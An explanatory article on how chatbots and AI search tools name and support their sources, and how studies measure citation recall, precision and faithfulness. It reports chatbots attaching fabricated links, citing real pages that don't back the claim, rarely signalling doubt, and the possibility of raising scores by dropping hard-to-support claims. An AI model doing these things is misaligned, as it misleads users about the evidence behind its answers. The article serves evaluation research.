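# Why chatbots are weak at naming and supporting their sources

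## What it means for a chatbot to give a source

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, among them ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Search engines have begun to answer in the same way. Google places a generated summary, the AI Overview, above its ordinary results, where it reaches 2.5 billion people a month according to Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*

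A list of search results shows where each piece of information comes from. A chatbot's answer shows this only if the chatbot adds citations, which are links, references or named sources attached to its claims. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false on its own, so one sentence may contain several. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that citations in scholarship have at least three functions: they let readers check a claim, credit whoever did the work, and trace where the information came from. Research on chatbots has dealt mostly with checking. A citation can work well for checking a claim even if the chatbot's information came from somewhere else.

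### Two ways of answering

A chatbot can answer from training alone. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The model's knowledge in the weights is what it can then state without looking anything up. Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, contrast this with a search engine, which keeps an index of the pages it has collected. A language model has no such index. Training turns documents into patterns spread across the weights, with no clear way to trace them back to any one document, and a single output usually reflects many documents. For example, a model may give the right caffeine limit for pregnancy because the figure appeared on many pages in its training data, so the answer doesn't come from any particular page.

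A chatbot can produce a citation in two ways. The model may generate the reference word by word, as it does the rest of the answer. The reference is then another claim, about the existence and contents of a document, and needs checking like any other. Or the software may search for a matching page after the answer is complete. Gemini's "Double Check" feature works roughly this way, linking to pages from Google's search results that support or contradict the answer. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can't Fact-Check AI* observes that these pages don't show how Gemini reached its answer.

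The other way of answering is retrieval, in which the system searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, alongside the question, before the model writes its answer. A citation can then mean that a claim came from a particular passage. But developers still have to add a mechanism for referring back to the documents, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*. In their survey of 134 papers, they counted 126 approaches that draw on outside documents and only 25 that try to attribute knowledge stored in the model's weights. Of the 126, 58% retrieve before the model writes, and 18% have the model write first and look for evidence afterwards.

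In practice, chatbots mix the two ways. A chatbot given passages can still draw on its weights, so a paragraph may take one claim from a passage and the next from training without showing which is which. Users may not know whether the chatbot searched at all. When Plagiarism Today asked six chatbots how the Enlightenment changed views of authorship and creativity, only Copilot and Perplexity returned any citations. According to the article, this is because chatbots search when someone asks for news but answer more general questions from the weights. One tester with a handful of prompts can't establish how common this is, but the explanation fits how these systems work.

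### Following one claim

Suppose a pregnant woman asks how much coffee she can drink, and the chatbot replies that she should have no more than 200mg of caffeine a day. The HSE, Ireland's public health service, publishes this limit. A citation is fully useful to her only if it meets seven conditions.

The chatbot has to name the source. "Health authorities recommend" gives a reader nothing to look up, and often a claim has no attribution at all. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and found that 20.8% of the statements in its AI Overviews were factual claims with no citation. Of the overviews on low-risk questions, 6.4% cited no sources, compared with 17.6% of those on high-risk questions, which included possible emergencies. Question length partly explains these figures, since overviews without sources were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk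 group among questions of 44 words or fewer.

The source also has to exist. A chatbot could credit the caffeine limit to a plausible leaflet that nobody ever published. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, contains a real case of this kind. One report mentioned Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys, which was true, but the web address it cited led nowhere, and the researchers found no sign in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, that the page had ever existed. (Archives miss pages, so this is strong evidence and a little short of proof.)

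A source is no help to a reader who cannot open it. The HSE might reorganise its website and leave the chatbot with a stale link, one that no longer works. A paywall has much the same effect. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, distinguish nominal from effective traceability: a link may be present but of little use to a reader who lacks the subscription, the specialist knowledge or the time to follow it.

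Next, the page must be on the topic. A page about caffeine and athletic performance would fail this test, and she would probably notice at once.

Support is harder to judge. A source supports a claim if reading the source backs up that specific claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gave this idea its standard form, called "attributable to identified sources". A simple test is whether one could honestly put "according to this page" in front of the claim. The 200mg limit passes, but the chatbot might also have said that two cups of coffee a day are fine. The HSE equates 200mg with two cups of instant coffee but only one cup of filtered or brewed coffee, and warns that coffee from a café may be stronger than coffee made at home. The same citation would then support the claim for instant coffee but not for filtered or brewed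 coffee, even though the link works and the page covers the right topic and contains the words "2 cups".

Most failed citations seem to fail at this point. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations of 14 models working as deep research agents, systems that run many searches and write a long report. With GPT-5.4, every link opened and 93.7% of citations led to relevant content, but only 47.7% supported the claim. The best model on support, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 76.8%. Newer models have since replaced these, and the percentages depend on the judge, a language model that decided whether each source supported the claim and counted uncertain cases as failures. Strict judging probably doesn't explain the drop from relevance to support, because the drop is so large and consistent.

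The sixth condition is that the model actually used the source. The 200mg figure might come from the model's weights, with the HSE page attached afterwards because it contains a matching number. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A citation can therefore support a statement without being faithful, and the reader sees the same answer and link either way. Estimates of how often the cited document had no causal effect range from 1.2% of claims, for the smallest model that Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested in *Cited but Unused*, to as many as 57% of citations in Wallat and colleagues' experiment.

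If the woman with the coffee opens the cited page and finds the limit there, she has confirmed it, however the number got into the answer. For her question, then, Abbas and colleagues seem to go too far in holding that a passage lacks confirmatory power when it agrees with a claim that did not come from it. She does lose any reason to trust the claims she leaves unchecked, because a citation no longer indicates that the chatbot worked from its sources. Wallat and colleagues make a better case for concern with law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that a reader may struggle to tell whether they support a claim.

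Finally, the source must be reliable and suitable for the person asking. The HSE page does well on reliability, since a public health service publishes it and it carries a review date of 30 July 2025. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care and graded by hand the websites that appeared most often. Sites of low or medium credibility made up nearly half of the citations in the overviews and in featured snippets, the older boxes that quote one web page. The medium grade included Wikipedia, non-profits and commercial health media as well as weaker sites, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the citations were unreliable. Even a reputable page can be unsuitable, as a page giving the caffeine limit for adults in general would be for someone who is pregnant.

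None of this shows whether the answer is true. A cited page can support a claim and still be wrong, and the Synopsys claim was correct although its reference was worthless. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% of the available points, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

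### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Complaints about chatbot sourcing tend to group together three faults that affect readers differently: giving no source, inventing a reference, and citing a real source that does not support the claim. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on patient information, reports all three under a single heading.

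When a chatbot gives no source, readers can at least see that it is missing and that they have to check the answer from scratch. An invented reference suggests that someone has already done the checking. A short search will often expose it, but the main difficulty is telling it from a stale link, since both can produce the same error message. The automatic link test that Onweller and colleagues used records a failure for a missing, blocked or slow page, so a low score doesn't measure how many references were invented.

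A real source that does not support the claim is the hardest of the three to catch, because the reader has to read the source to notice. One of the AI-written investment reports gave February 2024 as the date the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon, and cited the official case page. *Deep FinResearch Bench* found that the page gives the date as 3 November. In a more worrying example from the health audit, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the AI Overview advised keeping the child awake. Agnoli and colleagues found no such instruction on any of the cited pages. Across the whole audit, they estimated that cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%.

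The distinction also matters when reading statistics. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), earlier tests of deep research agents rated the reports' quality and the support for their claims without checking whether the cited addresses existed. A good result on one fault can also hide a bad result on another. A chatbot that cites only when the match is certain will have few bad citations but many claims without citations, so researchers report citation recall (the share of claims that their sources fully support) separately from citation precision (the share of citations that support their claim).

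### Why sourcing counts as explainability

Explainability usually means being able to understand how an AI system arrived at its output. Official definitions are broad enough to include sourcing. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". A citation fits this definition because it is evidence related to an output. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* also asks developers, where feasible and useful, to provide plain information on the sources of data or input behind an output.

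The broad definition is useful in practice because a citation lets readers judge an answer without seeing inside the model. Nobody can read a model's weights and see why it wrote 200mg, so a reader who wants to check that answer can open the HSE page instead.

A source given by a chatbot does not show how the model reasoned. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sources that corroborate an output from training data that contributed to it. They point out that corroboration does little to explain why the model produced the output. Peng and Feng go further and treat explainability and evidence as separate concepts. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, a study of chatbot answers about shingles, warns against equating sources in a response with transparency about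 the model, which also concerns training data and governance.

Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to define the word. Phillips and colleagues have a separate principle, explanation accuracy, which requires an explanation to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. For citations, that is close to requiring faithfulness. A supported citation explains why a reader might accept the claim, while a faithful one also shows that the cited page affected what the model wrote. Even a faithful citation doesn't show how the model weighed that page against other pages or against its training.

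There are four main possible explanations for why chatbots do poorly at all this. The rating scales may be partly to blame. In *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, a study of advice on fasting with kidney disease, ChatGPT-5 scored 4.6 out of 5 for relevance and 3.8 for making its sources clear, but a low mark for sourcing may reflect the questionnaire's criteria as well as the chatbot's shortcomings. Models may also learn a fact in training without learning which document it came from. The search system may give the model irrelevant, weak or incomplete pages before it starts writing. Finally, training and users' preferences may favour answers that look well sourced over answers whose sources support them.

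## How citation accuracy is tested

Most tests of citation accuracy split an answer into individual claims and check each one against the pages it cites. Health researchers often use rating scales such as DISCERN instead, where a person scores the whole answer, including how clearly it states its sources. Checking each claim is more work, but it shows which claims lack a source and which citations don't support their claims.

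The tester splits a chatbot's answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citations, fetches the cited pages, judges whether they support the claim, and computes the scores. Every step involves choices that can change the scores by many percentage points.

### From an answer to a score

Testers can grade a chatbot's citations by sentence or by claim. Suppose a chatbot tells a pregnant woman to have "no more than 200mg of caffeine a day, which is about two cups of coffee", and cites an HSE page that fully supports only the limit. A tester grading whole sentences would have to fail this one, even though the page supports one of its two claims. Grading each claim separately would give credit for the limit but not for the coffee comparison. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) graded sentences in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. For *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*,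 Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 split medical answers into single statements. A doctor checked 330 of these statements and found that all of them were in the original answers, but that GPT-4 had missed six others.

The tester also decides which statements need a citation. Liu and colleagues counted every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They left out only things like the chatbot's questions to the user and its remarks about itself.

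Pairing statements with their sources is hard because a link after two sentences may cover both or only the second, and some answers put all their links at the end. Wu and colleagues therefore compared every statement with every source in the answer, and counted a statement as supported if any one source backed it. This test is lenient, because a reader might have to open every link to find the one that supports a given statement.

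A program then downloads the cited pages, and a page that doesn't open can't support the claim. How much of each page the judge reads also matters. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) had models cite 100-word passages from a fixed collection, which are quick to check. Commercial chatbots usually cite whole web pages, where the supporting sentence could be anywhere.

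Next, a person or a model judge applies the "according to this page" test to each claim and its source. The verdicts go into two formulas:

*Citation recall = number of claims that their citations fully support ÷ number of claims that need a citation*

*Citation precision = number of citations that support their claim ÷ total number of citations*

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no other citation does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count. Researchers sometimes combine recall and precision into F1, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low.

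### A worked example

An answer has 8 claims and 10 citations. Five claims have full support, and 7 citations support their claim. Recall is 5/8, or 62.5%, and precision is 7/10, or 70%. Suppose also that the 3 failed citations belong to the 3 unsupported claims, one each. Changing the answer moves the scores as follows:

| Change to the answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 = 62.5% | 7/10 = 70% |
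| Add a citation that fully supports one of the unsupported claims | 6/8 = 75% | 8/11 = 72.7% |
| Add 2 good citations to claims that already have support | 5/8 = 62.5% | 9/12 = 75% |
| Add 5 citations that support nothing | 5/8 = 62.5% | 7/15 = 46.7% |
| Delete the 3 failed citations but keep their claims | 5/8 = 62.5% | 7/7 = 100% |
| Delete the 3 unsupported claims and their citations | 5/5 = 100% | 7/7 = 100% |

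Extra citations can raise precision without making more of the answer checkable. A chatbot can get perfect scores by leaving out claims that are hard to support, even if the user asked about them. Neither score penalises omissions, so a careful test also measures whether the answer is correct and complete.

How the tester splits the answer matters just as much. Five of the eight claims are supported, so recall is 62.5% when the tester counts claims. If each of the three unsupported claims shares a sentence with a supported one, the answer has five sentences and only two are fully supported. Counting sentences instead lowers recall to 40% for the same answer, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both count the same units.

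### The audit that set the pattern

Liu and colleagues used these measures in early 2023 to audit four search engines that wrote answers with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They gave each one 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators graded the answers, spending about four minutes on each answer that had citations. Most answers had one grader each, but a sample of 250 had three each, and any two graders agreed at least 82% of the time.

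On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The annotators also rated from 1 to 5 how helpful and informative each answer seemed.

| Search engine (early 2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
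| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat often gave no citations, which lowered the average recall. Without it, the average would be 65%. These figures are out of date because the products have since changed or been discontinued, but later studies kept the definitions.

The engine with the lowest citation precision seemed the most useful, and the one with the highest seemed the least useful. Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness, but they tested only four products. They suggest that copying text from the cited pages explains the correlation. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which its citations supported but which didn't answer the question.

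### Handing the grading to a program

Human grading on a large scale is slow and expensive to repeat, so Gao and colleagues built ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark to score citations automatically. It takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and gives the system being tested a fixed collection of passages to search. It then scores the citations using a natural language inference model, a program trained to determine whether one text implies another.

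For recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a sentence and checks whether together they imply it. For precision, ALCE counts a citation only if the sentence has full support and the citation either supports the sentence alone or is needed because the other citations can't support it without that one. The program can't label support as partial, so it can mark down a citation that a person would accept.

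Gao and colleagues also checked whether a system could cheat their test, ALCE. A system that returns the top search result as its answer and cites that result gets almost perfect citation scores. Scoring fluency and correctness as well exposes this shortcut, because the copied passage is unnaturally long, and cutting it to two sentences leaves out too much of the answer.

On one set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT scored 40.4% for correctness with retrieved passages and 38.3% when it answered from its weights. Citation recall fell much further, from 73.6% with the passages to 26.7% when ChatGPT answered from its weights and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Many of the sentences written from the weights were correct but resembled none of the passages.

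ALCE's average scores were close to those of human graders. For ChatGPT on the same questions, human graders scored recall at 74.7%, compared with 75.3% from ALCE. ALCE's individual verdicts were less reliable, matching the human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The averages can still be close because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Errors in automatic scoring stop cancelling out when a system uses the score to choose its answers. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest automatic recall. Recall as measured by ALCE rose by 8.6 points, to 83.9%, but human graders found a rise of only 4.6 points, to 79.3%. The answers had improved, but selection had also favoured those that the program wrongly passed.

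The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes later proposals to judge citations with language models instead of inference models, and to score single claims instead of sentences.

### Checking a model judge against doctors

Wu and colleagues applied this approach to medicine with a system called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models answered the questions, and GPT-4 then judged more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

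When GPT-4 used web search, sources supported 69.4% of its statements, and 54.3% of its answers had support for every statement. For the four models without search, sources supported between 14.3% and 42.2% of statements. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an account by members of the team, gives an example. GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator, but the source it cited discussed only the other type.

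Some of the shortfall came from missing sources. GPT-4 with search gave none in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. If those answers were of ordinary length, they would account for about two-thirds of its unsupported statements. The overall figure combines these visible omissions with citations that don't support the statements they're attached to, which readers can't detect from the answer alone.

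To check GPT-4's judgments, three doctors graded 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict smooths out one doctor's odd decisions. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 85%, 88% and 81% of the time. The average, about 85%, is close to the doctors' rate of agreement with each other, which is still a good result for a judge from early 2024.

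The doctors also reviewed 110 pairs of statements and sources that GPT-4 had rejected. They confirmed that 105 of the statements had no support, so few of GPT-4's rejections in that sample were mistaken. Because this check covered only rejected pairs, it could not show how many bad citations GPT-4 had accepted.

### How model judges go wrong

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic judges on seven datasets with human verdicts, balanced so that half the claims were supported. GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task scored about 80% on macro-F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 without the extra training scored only 59% on one dataset of specialist questions.

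The researchers then read 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In 66% of them, the model had missed or misread a detail, or had failed to draw an inference that people make easily. For example, one source described a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and the model accepted it as support for a claim that he had become a traitor.

Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model got only an extract. Some of these cases are arguably not the model's mistakes, and a few of the human labels may be wrong.

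Stricter instructions helped little. Li and colleagues told the model to check every detail, and it mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, accepting fewer bad citations but rejecting more good ones. This matters because a judge's leanings distort the final percentage in a predictable way:

*Measured support = true support × share of good citations accepted + (1 − true support) × share of bad citations accepted*

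Judging errors can make the gap between a good chatbot and a bad one seem smaller than it is. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of the citations that support their claims and wrongly accepts 10% of those that don't, a chatbot whose true rate of support is 90% will score 82%, and one whose true rate is 20% will score 26%. At a true rate of 50%, the errors cancel out and the score is correct.

The task is still hard for more recent models. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. In one pair, the claim was that the Taylor series, a tool from calculus, is a finite sum, and the cited textbook page was relevant but defined the series as an infinite sum. The judges' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to show which judge was best.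 Judges with similar scores could still differ in strictness. Only 18.4% of the citations supported their claim, so the test was much harsher than ordinary use and its scores aren't comparable with those of *AttributionBench*.

An automatic scorer that works on one kind of answer may fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, measured how often such scorers rank a supported claim above an unsupported one. An inference model did so 90% of the time on one set of short answers but 53% of the time on one set of long answers, barely better than chance. It did well on a different set of long answers, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

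A majority vote among several models can be wrong because models can share the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 examples, and the two agreed with each other much more than with people. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote has no link to the truth unless someone checks it against verified labels.

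Another concern is that a model may judge its own answers too leniently. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported about 85% accuracy for GPT-4 as a judge, but warned that the answers came from a Bing chatbot that also ran on GPT-4. Wu and colleagues looked for this bias and didn't find it. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors 89% of the time on Claude's answers and 88% on its own.

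People don't always agree either. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 87.8% of 49 claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. A better model wouldn't settle such borderline cases, because they depend on how much exaggeration to allow.

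Clear categories seem to help the judge. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort citations and answers on five dimensions. The model's chance-corrected agreement with the majority of three annotators was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect. It is sensible to compare the judge with people on a sample of the actual answers, as Onweller and colleagues did to calibrate theirs for the audit of 14 models. If a study also publishes the judge's errors in each direction, readers can correct its percentages with the formula above.

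### A test with a known answer

Testers can avoid much of this trouble by asking for a source they already know. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University did so in February 2025 and published the results that March in the Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The team took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article, choosing excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results. They then asked each chatbot for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

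The test covered ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Grok-2, a beta version of Grok-3, and Google's Gemini. Each chatbot received 200 excerpts, for a total of 1,600 queries. People graded the answers on whether they gave the right article, publisher and web address.

More than 60% of the answers were wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok-3 did worst, with 94%. Of Grok-3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. DeepSeek credited excerpts to the wrong source 115 times.

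The chatbots seldom signalled doubt or declined to answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but it signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined. Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

Some publishers had blocked the chatbots' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. CJR expected the chatbots to decline to answer in those cases and counted a wrong answer as a failure. But blocked access doesn't explain all the failures. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Google's crawler, yet Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

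The Tow Center's test is easy to grade and hard to dispute, but it measures something narrower than citation accuracy. Few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and finding the origin of a quotation is a different task from writing a claim that a page supports. A chatbot could fail the test by linking to a copy of the article on Yahoo News, even though a reader could use that copy to check a fact.

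### Asking the same question again

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and their searches can also vary, so the same question may produce different citations each time. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same question about cybersecurity ten times. A typical report cited 79 different web addresses. For every pair of reports, the researchers divided the number of addresses the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was just over 0.01, which means that two reports of typical length had about two addresses in common.

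The reports were more similar in content, with a median overlap of 0.12 in the organisations, products and other names they mentioned. The test covered one system and one broad question, and a narrow question with an obvious official source would probably give steadier citations. Citations can also be good despite low overlap, because different pages can support the same claim and one page can have several addresses.

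An audit that asks each question once can still measure an average well if it asks enough questions, because lucky and unlucky runs tend to balance out. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a medical audit, uses this reasoning to defend its overall rates, though it concedes that nobody could reproduce its exact references. The defence is weaker for small groups of questions, and the audit covered only ten topics.

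The Tow Center ran each query only once, and CJR warns that a repeat would probably give different outputs. With 200 answers per chatbot, Perplexity's 37% error rate has a margin of error of about seven points from chance alone, which is too small to explain its lead over Grok-3. The report also says that ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI. With so few excerpts, it could easily have identified three on another day, so the result is weak evidence about whether such deals help.

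Running each question several times would show how much the scores vary, and saving the cited pages would let others check the verdicts after the web has changed. A reader of a single answer has less evidence, because even if 90% of a system's citations are accurate on average, that answer may cite pages that no auditor has seen.

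## Sources as the lowest-rated item, and how far the rating scales are to blame

When doctors rate a chatbot's answers on several qualities, sources often get the lowest scores. In *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, the study of advice on fasting with kidney disease, two kidney specialists scored ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 16 items, each from 1 to 5. Both chatbots scored lowest on making clear how old their information was, and next lowest on pointing readers to additional sources and making clear which sources they had used.

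The items come from DISCERN, a 1999 questionnaire for judging written information about treatment choices. Items 1 to 8 cover reliability, items 9 to 15 cover how well the text describes the treatments, and item 16 asks for an overall rating. Items 4, 5 and 7 are the source items.

| DISCERN reliability item | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has clear aims | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 2. Achieves its aims | 4.3 | 4.1 |
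| 3. Is relevant | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| **4. Makes clear which sources it used** | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| **5. Makes clear when the information dates from** | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 6. Is balanced and unbiased | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| **7. Gives details of additional sources** | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 8. Refers to areas of uncertainty | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The date is the outlier, scoring at least a full point below every item that isn't about sources. Item 4 scored much closer to those items, the lowest of which got 4.0. The researchers averaged the two specialists' scores without checking how closely they agreed, so another pair of raters might not have put item 4 among the lowest three.

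None of DISCERN's source items tests whether a source exists or supports a claim, so a leaflet with a clear list of invented references could score 5 on item 4. Item 7 is broader, since a patient helpline can count as an additional source. DISCERN therefore measures whether a text gives information about its sources, which is a much easier test than the claim-by-claim checks of citation recall and precision.

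Under the simpler JAMA benchmark criteria, named after the Journal of the American Medical Association, a text gets one point each for naming its author, giving references, showing when it was last updated, and disclosing who owns or sponsors it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, put 20 common questions about postpartum depression to four chatbots. ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.30 out of 4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0. An average of 0.30 over 20 answers is six points in total, so at least 14 of ChatGPT-5's answers met none of the criteria. For gestational diabetes, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, found averages between 0 and 0.07 for the same four models.

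These models are accurate on the subject itself. ChatGPT-5 answered 97.5% of Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions correctly, and the other three answered about 93% correctly. Picking the right option is easier than advising a patient, but these results still contrast sharply with the JAMA scores.

Missing sources also lower overall scores, though perhaps by less than researchers imply. In Han, Li and colleagues' *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* (2026), explanations of three spinal operations averaged between 43.2 and 44.9 out of 80 on DISCERN. The researchers listed the lack of verifiable references first among the reasons for these scores, ahead of patchy coverage of risks and incomplete coverage of alternative treatments. But DISCERN's three source items can lower a score by at most 12 points, which is only a third of the roughly 36 points by which these explanations fell short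 of the maximum.

### Ratings that don't use these scales

*Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* (Yau, Saadat and colleagues, 2024), an early study of emergency advice, found a much wider gap using its own scoring sheet. In November 2023, the researchers asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Google Bard, Bing and Claude about ten problems, such as chest pain, fainting and a bad cold. Five emergency doctors rated each answer on eight qualities. They gave the top mark for clarity and understandability 85% of the time, for accuracy and completeness about 50%, and for the reliability and relevance of sources only 10%.

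Counting only top marks treats a decent list of sources the same as no list, which could exaggerate the gap. But most of the low marks here reflected missing sources, and ChatGPT gave almost no sources. Bing, which searched the web, got the top mark for sources 40% of the time, compared with between 0% and 10% for the others. The doctors agreed with each other only moderately. All four products have also changed since the study, so its results are best read as a record of how they performed at the time.

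Outside health, the best comparison comes from news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The report has separate findings on accuracy, direct quotations, sourcing, telling opinion from fact, editorialising, and context.

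The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems 20%. The journalists who rated the answers used neither DISCERN nor the JAMA criteria, so those scales can't be responsible for the gap between sourcing and accuracy.

One product may be responsible for much of it, however. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU put down largely to poor sourcing. Suppose each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers. If all of Gemini's problem answers had serious sourcing faults, the other three would have averaged only 16% on sourcing:

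*(4 × 31% − 76%) ÷ 3 = 16%*

That is the lowest possible average for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the true one may be higher. But it is below the 20% that all four chatbots averaged on accuracy, so the overall figures don't show that sourcing was a bigger weakness than accuracy for those three.

The results also date quickly. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests that no newer round had appeared by then.

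### Questions written for leaflets

A leaflet or web page usually has an author, a publisher and a date, and DISCERN and the JAMA criteria are used to check for these details. A chatbot writes its answer when someone asks, so "When was this information produced?" could refer to the day of the answer, the end of the model's training, or the year of the guideline behind the advice. Raters have to pick one meaning, and different choices could produce very different scores.

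That may explain an odd result from Saudi Arabia. In *Evaluation of Arabic-Language AI Chatbot Responses to Migraine-Related Questions* (Aljaafari, Aljumah and colleagues, 2026), four neurologists rated answers in Arabic on DISCERN's eight reliability items. DeepSeek scored 4.78 for making the date clear and only 1.27 for making its sources clear. The near-perfect mark for dates is very unlikely to have come from dated references if the answers barely identified any sources. The date item was far from DeepSeek's weakest, whereas the kidney specialists had given it their lowest marks.

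The JAMA criteria also fit chatbots badly because users of ChatGPT can see which company runs it, but its answers don't normally include this information. Yang and colleagues sensibly removed chatbot names and other identifying details so that raters wouldn't be biased by knowing which product they were judging, but this also removed information relevant to authorship and ownership. Even a chatbot that referenced and dated everything would therefore have been unlikely to score more than 2 out of 4.

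Answers could still earn the point for references, but at most six of ChatGPT-5's 20 answers earned it, and none from the other three chatbots did. The unsuitable criteria explain why no answer could score 4, but not why so few gave any references.

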